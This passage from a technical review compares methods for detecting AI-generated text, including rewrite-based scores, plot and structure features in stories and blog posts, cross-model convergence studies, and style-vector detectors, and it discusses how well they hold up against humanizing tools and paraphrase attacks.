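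Detection seems to work about equally well whether or not the rewriting model also wrote the text. For texts by GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.814 when GPT-4o did the rewriting and 0.810 when Qwen3-4B did it. The final probability also varies little between repeated rewrites of the same text, with a standard deviation of about 0.012. Sampling settings matter somewhat more, and always choosing the most likely token lowered the AUROC of *Triospect* by about 3%.

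Adding scores for the rewrites helps some detectors but not others. When Bao and colleagues added them, log-perplexity, log-rank and the retrained scoring model of Chen and colleagues all improved. RADAR and another supervised detector did not, probably because their training had not prepared them for text in such a plain style.

### Two scores or three

The 2025 method uses only two scores, one for the simplified rewrite and one for the original text. Bao and colleagues tested each candidate on 1,000 pairs of texts and found that the original text revealed AI expression better than either of the expression-preserving rewrites. This makes sense because a rewrite replaces some of the wording it is supposed to preserve, as the kitten story did. But the original text also contains its content, so its score reflects both content and expression, while the score for the simplified rewrite reflects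 content alone, as far as the rewriting works.

*Triospect* keeps both scores and adds a third for the expression-preserving rewrite.

| | 2025 method | *Triospect* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts scored | Original, simplified rewrite | Original, simplified rewrite, generic-topic rewrite |
| Usual rewriting model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
| Classifier | A two-dimensional binary classifier | A Gaussian density for each class |
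| Samples for full accuracy | About 200 | About 20 human–AI pairs |

The third score adds little. With Fast-DetectGPT as the detector, it raised the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.901 on Humanize-16K and from 0.880 to 0.891 on RAID, a benchmark that includes deliberately altered texts. It mainly helps against small alterations that leave sentence patterns intact, such as invisible spaces or letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet. Most of the improvement over ordinary Fast-DetectGPT comes from the content score, so in practice *Triospect* is close to the 2025 method with a cheaper rewriting model and a more explicit classifier.

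Bao and colleagues report that even with the cheaper rewriting model, their method takes about 2.1 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for Fast-DetectGPT alone. At those speeds, 1,000 essays would take 35 minutes instead of a little over three. With GPT-4o as the rewriting model, each text takes 6.5 seconds. Raidar, a rewrite-and-compare detector that makes seven versions of each text, takes 19.5 seconds.

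Lowering the limit on each rewrite from the usual 200 tokens to 25 reduces the time to 0.5 seconds, and the AUROC on Humanize-16K falls only from 0.901 to 0.870. Fast-DetectGPT alone scores 0.770, so about three quarters of the improvement remains. This is puzzling, because 25 tokens is roughly one sentence and cannot restate the ideas of a whole essay. Perhaps the first sentence of a simplified text is enough to show how specific the rest is, or perhaps the score reflects something other than ideas.

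### From scores to a probability

To combine the scores, *Triospect* needs calibration samples, which are texts already known to be written by humans or AI. It scores these texts and fits a Gaussian density to each class. With one score, this density is a bell curve, defined by a mean and a standard deviation. With two or three scores, it is a cloud that is densest in the middle, and its shape also depends on how the scores vary together.

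For a new text with scores x, let ρ_H(x) be the density of the human cloud at that point and ρ_M(x) the density of the AI cloud. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text is AI-generated:

p(M | x) = ρ_M(x) / (λ · ρ_H(x) + ρ_M(x))

Here λ is the number of human texts expected for every AI text. It is 1 if the two are equally common.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. It uses only the original and content scores, treats them as independent and sets λ to 1. Human texts average 0.5 on the original score and 1.0 on the content score, while AI texts average 3.0 and 2.5. All the standard deviations are 1. The content averages are closer together than the original averages because rewriting makes all the texts more alike.

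Suppose a humanized AI text has scores of (0.6, 2.6). The humanizing tool has moved the text's original score close to the human average, but its content score is still close to the AI average. The density of a bell curve at z standard deviations from its mean is exp(−z²/2), leaving out a constant that cancels.

- **Original score.** The text is 0.1 deviations from the human mean and 2.4 from the AI mean, so the densities are 0.995 and 0.056. This score is about 18 times as likely for a human text.
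- **Content score.** The text is 1.6 deviations from the human mean and 0.1 from the AI mean, so the densities are 0.278 and 0.995. This score is about 3.6 times as likely for an AI text.

Multiplying the two densities for each class gives 0.277 for human and 0.056 for AI. The probability of AI is therefore 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.277), or about 0.17. The content score favored the correct class, but the original score outweighed it.

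Suppose instead that the calibration samples include humanized texts. Some AI samples then have low original scores, so the AI mean on that score falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation grows to 1.5. The new text is only 0.77 standard deviations from this mean. Its density is exp(−0.77²/2) / 1.5, or about 0.50. The division by 1.5 is needed because a wider bell curve is also lower. Multiplying by the unchanged content density gives 0.49, and the probability of AI becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.277), or about 0.64.

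The table adds an average human text and an average undisguised AI text.

| Text | Scores | Calibrated without humanized texts | Calibrated with humanized texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Undisguised AI | (3.0, 2.5) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Humanized AI | (0.6, 2.6) | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The humanized text's content score is equally informative in both columns. The columns differ because a low original score is no longer strong evidence of a human author. The drawback is that the average human text also looks more suspicious than before. The result also depends on the assumed share of AI texts. With four human texts for every AI one, the figure of 0.64 would fall to 0.31.

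The AI class mixes disguised and undisguised texts, but describing its original score with two bell curves, one centred on 3.0 and one on 0.5, instead of a single wide one would change the result only from 0.64 to 0.65. Similarly, on real data, Bao and colleagues found that using two to five Gaussians per class changed the AUROC by no more than 0.005.

The assumption of independence matters more. In their tests on RAID, the original and content scores correlated at 0.80 under synonym-substitution attacks and 0.69 under other attacks. If the correlation within each class of the toy example were 0.7, the figure of 0.17 would drop to 0.02, because few AI samples would have both a low original score and a high content score.

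A simpler rule would give each score its own threshold. With both thresholds at 1.75, halfway between the class averages in the first calibration, the toy text would count as human in expression and AI in content, which is the correct description of a humanized text. Li and colleagues used a rule of this kind to sort real texts into the four kinds of authorship, and its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. Separate thresholds ignore how far each score is from the cut-off and how the scores vary together. That alone is unlikely to make two informative scores worthless, so badly placed thresholds may also be to blame. Either way, the result is stronger evidence about that rule than about the joint classifier.

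Combining the original and content scores also helps when the classifier is not Gaussian. *T-Detect* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined them with a support vector regressor, which learns a boundary without assuming bell curves, and again found that the pair beat either score alone. The paper needs some caution because it states that an AI system did about 95% of the work, and because its new detector divides the curvature by a fixed constant, which by itself cannot change how texts rank. However, the test of the two scores with ordinary Fast-DetectGPT does not depend on the new detector, and it agrees with the earlier results.

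### What the calibration samples contain

Calibration takes very few texts. In the 2025 experiments, ten random samples were enough for the two-score method to beat its baseline on RAID. *Triospect* reached an AUROC of 0.910 on Humanize-16K with 20 pairs, slightly more than the 0.901 it reached with the full development set, though the difference may be due to chance. Few samples are enough because there are few parameters to estimate. A Gaussian for three scores has three means, three variances and three covariances, so the two classes together have 18 parameters.

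Bao and colleagues tested whether a calibration carries over to unfamiliar material. Leaving the model that wrote the test texts out of the calibration data made almost no difference. Leaving out the texts' subject area, such as news or student essays, lowered the AUROC by 0.004 on average. Calibrating on English alone gave an AUROC of 0.841 on French news, the same as calibrating on English and French together. Calibrating with one rewriting model and testing with another also caused almost no loss.

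But neither the 2025 paper nor *Triospect* reports a test in which the calibration samples left out the attack being tested. In both, the development and test samples come from the same benchmarks and include the same humanizing methods or adversarial alterations. The published results therefore correspond to the right-hand column of the toy table. If a school calibrates its detector this month and meets a new humanizing tool next month, its results might be closer to the middle column.

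The missing experiment would be easy to run. Humanize-16K uses six humanizing methods, so researchers could calibrate on five and test on the sixth, holding out each method in turn. The results might well be good, because commercial tools tend to push the original score in the same direction, so calibrating on samples from one could help the classifier detect text from another.

Some of the robustness cannot come from calibration. In 2025, Bao and colleagues found that the content score alone had a higher AUROC than ordinary Fast-DetectGPT, meaning it was better at ranking texts with AI content, including humanized ones, above texts with human content. Computing the AUROC of a single score involves no fitted densities. An unfamiliar tool could still reduce the further gains from combining the scores.

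## The case for content: plot, argument and structure as evidence

Bao and colleagues still compute their content score from word probabilities, although the words are those of a plain restatement. Russell and colleagues use no probabilities in *StoryScope*. They ask fixed questions about each story and give their classifier only the answers, which serve as structural features.

### From stories to answers

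The 10,272 human stories came from anthologies in Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. For each story, a Gemini model wrote a prompt of at most 120 words with the premise, a character or place, and a sense of the theme. Versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Kimi each wrote a story from the prompt. With the human originals, and after 24 refusals, this made 61,608 stories. The rest of the process had five steps:

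1. GPT-5.1 summarised each story in a template with ten sections: characters, relationships, events, plot, structure, setting, time, revelation, perspective and style.
2. For 100 prompts set aside for this purpose, GPT-5.1 compared the templates of all six versions, without knowing who wrote which, and noted where they differed.
3. From these notes, GPT-5.1 proposed questions with fixed answers. Three rounds gave 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304.
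4. Gemini 3 Flash read each full story and answered all 304 questions.
5. A classifier learned to tell human from AI stories using the answers.

The classifier was XGBoost, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. One tree might split the stories by whether the narrator comments on the theme, then split each group by whether there are subplots. Russell and colleagues kept all six versions of a story together when they divided the data into training and test sets, so no test story's premise appeared in training.

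The templates influenced which questions emerged. In an early trial, the researchers had the model compare the raw stories instead. Only six of the 20 most useful features were the same, and the new ones tended to concern vocabulary, humour and imagery. In step 4, however, Gemini read the original prose to answer the questions, so wording could still have influenced its answers.

To separate out style, Russell and colleagues removed all 39 questions in the style section and eight others that an audit by GPT-5.4 found to depend on style, leaving 257. Under their rule, a question is about style if it can be answered only from the texture of the prose, such as its sentence rhythm. Questions about the use of flashbacks therefore stayed in. So did questions about the density of sensory description, which is more debatable.

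Two people checked Gemini's work by answering 240 questions about 12 stories. Their agreement with Gemini, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.91 and 0.77, while their agreement with each other was 0.74. Gemini therefore seems about as reliable as a human reader. However, 240 answers can cover at most 240 of the 304 questions, and most of those only once or twice, so the check can't show which questions are reliable. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), which examines StoryScope's features, notes that the perspective features do not fully measure voice (who tells the story) and focalization (whose point of view determines what readers learn) as narrative theorists use the terms.

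### How the AI stories differed

Russell and colleagues identified 30 core features that separated human stories from those of all five models. These features contributed strongly to the classifier's decisions, even after the researchers retrained it on resampled data. The table gives some of the largest differences.

| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys emotion mainly through the body | 81% | 38% |
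| Has no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Uses dialogue for philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| Treats the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 38% | 59% |
| Refers to other works by name | 24% | 47% |
| Conveys emotion mainly by naming it | 8% | 29% |

In the puppy story, "the owner was grateful" names an emotion. An AI story would be more likely to have the owner's hands tremble as she reaches for the dog. Human stories also jumped about in time somewhat more, averaging 2.40 on the five-point scale against 2.12. (Russell and colleagues' text says that 67% of human stories and 39% of AI stories break the fourth wall, but their table shows that these figures are averages of 0.67 and 0.39 on an ordinal scale.)

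None of these features identifies an author by itself. If human and AI stories are equally common, a story whose narrator comments on the theme has a 60% chance of being AI-generated, since 77 / (77 + 52) is about 0.60. Suppose it also has no subplots, conveys emotion mainly through the body and names no other work. If the four features were independent, the odds would be

(77/52) × (79/57) × (81/38) × (76/53) ≈ 6.3

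to 1 in favour of AI, a probability of 86%. The true figure is probably lower because the features overlap. A story with a single tidy plot, for instance, has fewer places to hide a flashback. When Russell and colleagues removed any one of the nine groups of structural features, the classifier lost at most 1.2 points of macro-F1, which suggests that the groups carry much of the same information. All 257 together gave a macro-F1 of 0.93.

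Some of the differences may come from the experiment's design. The prompt-writing instructions asked for the story's theme, and one published example includes the statement that the heroine's case "challenges her academic detachment". Including the theme in the prompt could make the AI story's narrator more likely to state it. Length may also matter, because the DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi stories averaged about 3,000 words and the human ones 6,400, which left less room for subplots in the AI stories. Length can't explain the whole result, though, because the classifier did equally well on a subset matched for length. The human stories had also been selected and probably edited, while each AI story was a first draft.

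The stories also differed from one AI model to another. Gossip mattered to the plot in 64% of GPT's stories, against 44–55% for the other sources, and events escalated least in Claude's. A classifier using only structural features identified the correct source out of six 68% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Most of its errors confused one AI model with another, especially Gemini with DeepSeek.

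### Measuring how unusual a story is

Russell and colleagues also used the features to measure rarity, which they treat as a rough proxy for originality. They turned each story's answers into a list of numbers, x, and found the 25 stories with the most similar lists, x₁ to x₂₅. The rarity of the story is its average distance from them:

rarity(x) = (‖x − x₁‖ + … + ‖x − x₂₅‖) / 25

Here ‖x − x₁‖ is the straight-line distance in hundreds of dimensions. A story with a common combination of answers has close neighbours and a low score. The researchers then converted the scores to percentiles.

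Human stories had a mean rarity percentile of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for AI stories. The human version was the rarest of the six versions in 57.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. But rarity is weak evidence about a single story, since the rarest 1% of the test stories contained 42 human stories and 41 AI ones. The test had five times as many AI stories as human ones, so a human story was still about five times as likely to be in that group.

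The rarity score also depends on the mix of stories. The pool had five AI stories for every human one, so a human story could look rare just because there were fewer human stories. A fairer comparison measures how far each story lies from the average for its own source. The human stories were 22% more spread out by this measure, so human writers did vary more, but the gap in rarity probably overstates the difference.

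### The same method on company blogs

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) repeated the *StoryScope* study on 2,250 blog posts from 268 companies, all archived before ChatGPT's release. A model inferred a brief from each post, and the five models used in *StoryScope* each wrote a post from every brief, producing 11,250 in total. Madler runs Sitefire, a company that sells a product for making web pages more visible in AI search answers, and both human annotators have ties to the company. The prompts, code and aggregate results are public, but researchers have to request the data for individual posts.

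Blog posts have no plot or characters, so Madler had a model devise a new template from human posts, with sections on topics such as evidence, audience and the order of the argument. The process produced 457 candidate questions, and Madler removed the vague, duplicate and unreliable ones. The AI posts had titles and often headings and bullet points, while the human posts were plain text extracted from archived pages, so a classifier could have used formatting to tell them apart. Madler therefore changed the format of sample posts, asked the questions again and dropped 11 whose answers shifted too much. Of the 203 questions that remained, 176 were structural.

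Madler calls the typical AI post "tidy" and "self-announcing". It states its thesis and outlines what follows before the first section. It contrasts an old way of working with a modern one, as in Madler's example, "Paper checklists were built for a slower era." It explains things in a confident institutional voice and ends by restating the thesis. The restated ending was 65 percentage points more common in AI posts than in human ones, the contrast between old and new 50 points, and the early thesis 42 points. The first two gaps are larger than any in the fiction table. Human posts more often mentioned specific dates or periods and were more often under 800 words.

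The difference in rarity was also larger. Human posts had a mean percentile of 0.835 and AI posts 0.436, and the rarest group contained 146 human posts and two AI posts. This may be partly because some human posts were interviews, transcripts or roundups, which the models almost never wrote. Having five AI texts for every human text also makes the human posts seem rarer, as it did in fiction, but the human posts were 41% more spread out around their own average.

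Structural features alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.97, and Madler reports that they still worked well when the models reworded their posts. The procedure chose questions that separated these six sources in this kind of text, so Madler doesn't conclude that blog posts are easier to classify than stories. The study also shares a weakness with *StoryScope*. The human author knew the business, while the models had only a brief, so some of the differences may reflect missing information.

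*SlopShape* is a useful replication because it found the same general pattern in a very different genre. It used the same five models and much of the same procedure, however, so it is less independent than a new design would be. Madler also found five defects in the code released with *StoryScope*. One was a comparison prompt that did not match the method described in the paper, so Madler rewrote it to match.

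### Different models, similar ideas

Several studies suggest that different models tend to produce many of the same plots, so a detector may not have to learn every plot separately for each model.

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 continuations mentioned a bakery.

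To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues divided 100 human stories and their AI counterparts into short segments. They cut each story off at successive points and had a model write 20 new continuations from each point. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained a plot development like the one in the original segment. The uniqueness score of segment i is

SGᵢ = Σⱼ λʲ · (−log pᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ λʲ

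where pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from the first j segments that repeat the development in segment i, and j runs from 1 to i − 1. If half of them repeat it, −log p is 0.69, and if one in 20 does, it is 3.0. The constant λ is 0.9, which gives more weight to repeats that appear when the model has seen less of the story.

Human stories had much higher uniqueness scores than AI ones. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for stories by another model, LLaMA-3, the scores rose by only 0.6 on one set of stories and 1.6 on another, while the gap between human and LLaMA-3 stories was over 6. The two models therefore tended to invent the same developments. Paraphrasing ten human stories lowered their uniqueness scores by 4% on average and their perplexity by 15%, so the uniqueness score seems to depend more on plot than on wording. However, it measures only how unlikely a model is to invent a development,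 and other people given Kafka's opening might also have sent the man left.

The same gap weakens a better-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and compared the answers using vectors that represent their meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe the lower range as only a reference for the scale, since two answers to the same request will have more in common.

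In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a stricter baseline by measuring the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the original similarity came from sharing a topic and a format.

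Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. Among 43 models from the earlier study, the figure was 90.2%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid volunteers online but stopped because they suspected most of the submissions were AI-generated.

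When given almost no guidance, models repeat even small details from story to story. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using requests such as "Write a story." About half contained a lighthouse, more than a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88.3% used at least one of 11 words. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary novels. A detailed premise would presumably replace many of these defaults, and a later model may have others. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes a recurring plot in Chinese stories generated by models, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

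*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) supplies the missing human comparison, at least for fiction. The study used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, where people had posted stories within 15 minutes of one another and so had little chance to copy. Ten models answered the same prompts. Readers then saw one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a human and a different model, readers chose the AI story 91% of the time.

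Human stories resembled one another much less. In a larger automatic comparison, the plot of a human story was closer to that of another human story than to that of an AI story only 30.8% of the time. D K and Hatzel suggest that the most advanced models converge on a kind of average narrative, and telling models to make each story as different as possible from earlier ones did little to change this. A teacher with 30 essays on the same question might notice that ten of them make the same argument. With only one essay, a conventional argument is much weaker evidence of AI use, because many students may have written something similar.

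## The case for style: wording as a fingerprint

An essay on school uniforms may make only four or five arguments, but its author chooses hundreds of words and decides how to punctuate and arrange every sentence. Each habit in these choices is weak evidence of who wrote the text, but there are many habits, and someone who rewords the essay is unlikely to change them all.

Suppose a detector checks 100 habits, each of which appears in 60% of AI texts and 30% of human ones. A typical AI text shows 60 of them. If rewording removes one in six, 50 remain, and fewer than one human text in 40,000 would show at least 50. With only ten such habits, the reworded text would show five, and about 15% of human texts would show at least five. These invented figures assume the habits are independent. Real habits tend to occur together, since a person who writes "utilise" probably also writes "furthermore".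 As a result, 100 real habits provide less evidence than 100 independent ones, and a formal human writer may have many of them.

### Habits that a program can count

In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) tested how well a program could detect AI-generated text from visible writing habits alone. They wrote regular expressions (search patterns for text) to count features such as dashes, curly quotation marks, connectives like "Moreover", casual phrases like "kinda" and stock words like "showcase". A simple classifier trained on the counts had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of AI-generated, polished and rewritten texts, and 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL, which includes deliberately altered texts.

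Those are good scores for such a crude method, although Vishnyakov and Gaintseva chose the patterns after inspecting what their full detector had learned. A few patterns also catch features that are hardly stylistic, such as stray capitals in the middle of a word, which come from attempts to disguise a text.

The full detector uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text. At every layer, training finds a direction that separates human texts from AI ones, and the detector scores a new text by how closely its activations align with those directions. It scored 0.13 to 0.24 higher than the visible habits did on MIRAGE and 0.09 to 0.12 higher on DetectRL. Subtler style may explain some of that gap, but activations also represent meaning, so the whole gap can't be attributed to style.

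Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, used 30 broader measures, including the variety of grammatical patterns, the spread of sentence lengths and the number of grammar mistakes. On PAN CLEF, a benchmark of essays, news and fiction, human texts averaged 14 mistakes, compared with six in AI texts, and their sentences varied much more in length. The best classifier scored an F1 of 0.97. On COLING, a more varied benchmark, these differences were small, and classifiers trained on PAN CLEF scored only 0.67 to 0.77.

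The most useful measures also differed between the benchmarks. A classifier trained on PAN CLEF relied most on the mix of parts of speech, while one trained on COLING relied most on the number of paragraphs, which may reflect how somebody formatted the file more than who wrote it. The COLING classifier's own F1 of 0.80 is also misleading because it covers only the AI class. In a sample of 10,000 texts, the classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, or 74%, as AI-generated.

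Word lists are the best-known evidence of AI style. Researchers compile them by comparing what people and models write, or by looking for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares word counts in human and model continuations, and its English list includes "align", "crucial" and "revolutionize". *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) looks for changes over time in 1.8 million articles. From March 2023 to December 2025, marker words appeared 82% more often than their earlier trend predicted, while control words appeared 16% less often than predicted.

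A rise like that is strong evidence about a whole literature but not about any single text. In the engineering abstracts, "delve" rose from 0.7 to 8.1 uses per million words, but even at the higher rate, only about one 200-word abstract in 600 would contain it. A detector for single texts has to combine many such words with other stylistic habits, or learn a general preference for machine phrasing, as the retrained scoring model of Chen and colleagues does.

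### Vectors trained to tell authors apart

Lists and regular expressions cover only the habits that somebody thought to count. A style representation is a vector computed from a text by a model trained to produce similar vectors for texts by the same author, whatever the topic. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the use of these vectors to detect AI text.

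They trained their main model on Reddit comments by five million people. Training pulls together the vectors of comments that one person posted at different times and pushes apart those of comments by different people. This is contrastive training, and a typical form of it minimises

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of two samples by the same author, each sₖ is the similarity to a sample by another author, and τ is a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences between these similarities. With τ at 0.1 and one other author, a same-author similarity of 0.6 and a different-author similarity of 0.5 give a loss of 0.31. If training lowers the different-author similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.02. When a person posts about football one year and cooking the next, the subject doesn't help match the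 two comments, so the model has to find something else they share, such as punctuation or favourite phrases.

None of this requires any machine text. The detector needs that only afterwards, as a reference:

score(x) = cos( f(x), c )

where f(x) is the style vector of the text being tested and c is the combined style vector of a few known machine texts. A high score means that the text resembles the reference. A teacher could make a reference by giving the essay question to several chatbots.

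Rivera Soto and colleagues found that the features that distinguish one person from another also distinguish people from language models. They tested the method on models and subjects absent from training, and some of the texts came from models told to copy a particular reviewer's style. They measured only the part of the AUROC at or below a 1% false positive rate, rescaled so that 0.5 still means guessing. When ten short texts were judged together, style vectors scored 0.96 and meaning vectors 0.72. Ten texts came to at most about 1,000 words. Accuracy was lower with fewer texts, since a habit such as repeating a rare word shows only in a longer sample.

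### The same 100 samples, compared in two ways

A style detector might beat Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars only because it has samples of the suspected model's writing, which they don't get. To rule this out, *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) compares two detectors that are given the same 100 texts from the unmodified model. StyleDetect compares a new text's style vector with those of the 100 texts, and SemDetect compares their meaning vectors.

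They then tested both on machine-generated Reddit comments designed to evade detection. Some came from models given extra training towards outputs that a detector rated as human. A paraphrasing tool or another model had reworded others. The 100 reference texts stayed the same, so if an attack had erased the original model's style, StyleDetect's scores should have dropped. They mostly stayed high, with an average AUROC of 0.95 against 0.73 for SemDetect.

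This result is weaker evidence against content than it first appears. Meaning vectors largely reflect subject matter, and the models replied to the same kinds of Reddit comments as people did. The average of 100 replies about games, laptops and politics is a blend of subjects, and there is little reason to expect a machine's reply to be closer to that blend than a person's. SemDetect contains nothing like the plot questions of Russell and colleagues or the plain restatements of Bao and colleagues, so the comparison does not test those two measures of content. It does show that style vectors carry information that meaning vectors lack.

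Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that style persists because each person writes differently, so there is no single human style for a model to imitate. Training a model to sound less like a machine doesn't move it towards any particular writer's style. One model they trained to evade Fast-DetectGPT wrote a blog snippet about watching the snow with a mug of cocoa, in which a snowflake is "a gentle reminder of joyous seasons ahead". The training had made the model's text less predictable, but the snippet still reads like a chatbot's.

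The argument is plausible, though it doesn't quite explain the scores. StyleDetect measures only how close a text is to known machine texts. If an attack moved a text far from all of them, StyleDetect would classify it as human even if no person had written that way. The high scores therefore mean that these attacks barely changed the machine's style. The same researchers also built a paraphraser that copies a specific person's writing, and it evaded every detector they tried on single short texts.

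### Learning style by undoing a paraphrase

Style vectors are known to pick up topic as well as style. If someone posts mainly about gardening, the word "compost" helps identify their comments, and contrastive training will reward the model for relying on it. One remedy is to choose harder pairs: comments by the same person in different forums, and comments by different people in the same forum. This requires labels for both author and topic.

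Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, take another approach. They define style as whatever a paraphrase changes, and train a model called LUSR to capture it:

1. A language model paraphrases a human text t, producing P(t).
2. A fixed encoder computes a meaning vector m from t, and a trainable encoder computes a style vector s from t.
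3. A second language model receives P(t), m and s, and tries to reconstruct t word for word.
4. Training adjusts the style encoder and the second model to reduce the loss, −log p(t | P(t), m, s).

Suppose a person wrote that Jane "scooped the wee thing up" and the paraphrase is that she picked up the small dog. The paraphrase and the meaning vector both convey what happened. To recover the original wording, the second model also needs information that the writer is informal and perhaps Scottish, which only the style vector can supply. The meaning encoder is kept fixed because training both encoders could split the information between the two vectors differently. When Rivera Soto and colleagues trained both, the score with five reference texts fell from 0.96 to 0.91, again counting only false positive rates up to 1%. The best earlier style vectors scored 0.89 on the same test.

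The method needs no author labels for its training objective, although the researchers did use Reddit accounts to pick a varied set of writers.

They also tested how well the vectors separated style from topic. The easier test measured whether the vectors matched sentences by style when content gave no clue. The harder one measured whether they matched a sentence with one in the same style about something else or with one that had the same meaning in a different style. LUAR is the family of vectors from the 2024 detector, CISR uses the harder pairs described above, and StyleDistance was trained on artificial examples designed to separate style from content.

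| Vectors | Correct when content gave no clue | Correct when content competed |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 82% | 5% |
| CISR | 78% | 24% |
| StyleDistance | 85% | 30% |
| LUSR | 84% | 25% |

All four recognise style, but when style and content conflict, even the best of them follows content 70% of the time, and LUAR does so 95% of the time. In the detection experiments, people and models wrote about similar topics, which limits how much topic could have helped. If the reference consists of essays on school uniforms, however, a human essay on uniforms might score higher than the same student's essay on volcanoes.

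LUSR's style vector can also store content that its meaning encoder misses. If a paraphrase drops the £45 price of a blazer and the meaning vector doesn't record it either, the style vector can reduce the training loss by storing it. Some of the specific detail that earlier sections treated as content could then count as style.

A detector can also get a style signal directly by comparing a text with a paraphrase of it, as some older detectors do. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Stylistic Consistency Profiling*, paraphrase a text several times and measure how much of its wording stays the same. One measure divides the number of word sequences that appear in both versions by the number that appear in either. A high result suggests AI text. Their classifier also uses how similar the versions are in meaning, so it isn't purely a test of style.

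### How quickly the habits date

The best support for Russell and colleagues' complaint that AI style is fleeting comes from the word lists. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" declined after it became famous as an AI word in early 2024, while other words that models favour kept rising. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, cite that finding and measure a broader decline. They counted 38 marker words in 207,111 papers. To help estimate how often the words appear in assisted prose, they used 392 papers whose authors had declared using a model. They estimated that the rate in assisted prose fell from about 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 to about 1.5 times by 2026.

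Despite the decline, Saad and Ting estimate that 54% of the astronomy papers from 2025 had AI assistance, although other reasonable assumptions give figures from 36% to 80%. A detector that kept its 2023 word list and threshold would therefore have missed a growing share of assisted papers as they became more common.

Papers at CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, show a similar pattern. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found that marker words spiked around 2024 and then faded. They also found that the prose had begun to grow denser before ChatGPT was available, so a detector that treats dense prose as a sign of AI would flag some people for following a trend in their field.

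Writers are one cause of the fading. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports that people's writing moved towards the patterns of language models in early 2023 and partly back from late 2023, which it attributes to people avoiding phrases that sounded like AI. The models also change. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) compared the vocabulary of five models and found that it depended more on a model's year than on its maker. For instance, a Korean model from December 2024 used the verb for "contribute" in 72% of its drafts, close to the 77% of an OpenAI model from the same year. With only five models, this is suggestive at best. People also pick up the words, so a word can lose its value as evidence even if models keep using it. Kosch and colleagues cite a study that found these words becoming more common in unscripted academic speech on podcasts.

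Broader measures of style can also fail on new models. Pudasaini and colleagues tested their classifiers on text from three models released after the training data. The classifier trained on PAN CLEF missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The classifier trained on COLING missed 18% of Gemini's texts and about 3% of the other two models' texts. All three models came out within about a month, so these gaps reflect differences between the models more than the passage of time.

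Style vectors are easier to keep current because adding a new model requires only new reference texts, not retraining. LUSR also has a version that works without reference texts from the suspected model. It learns a small region of style space that contains known machine texts and treats anything far outside that region as human, on the assumption that people's styles vary more than models' do. On models absent from its training data, this version had an AUROC of 0.97, and an ordinary supervised classifier had 0.93. On unfamiliar subject areas, however, LUSR had 0.91 and the classifier had 0.95. The vectors may therefore depend more on the kind of writing than on the model.

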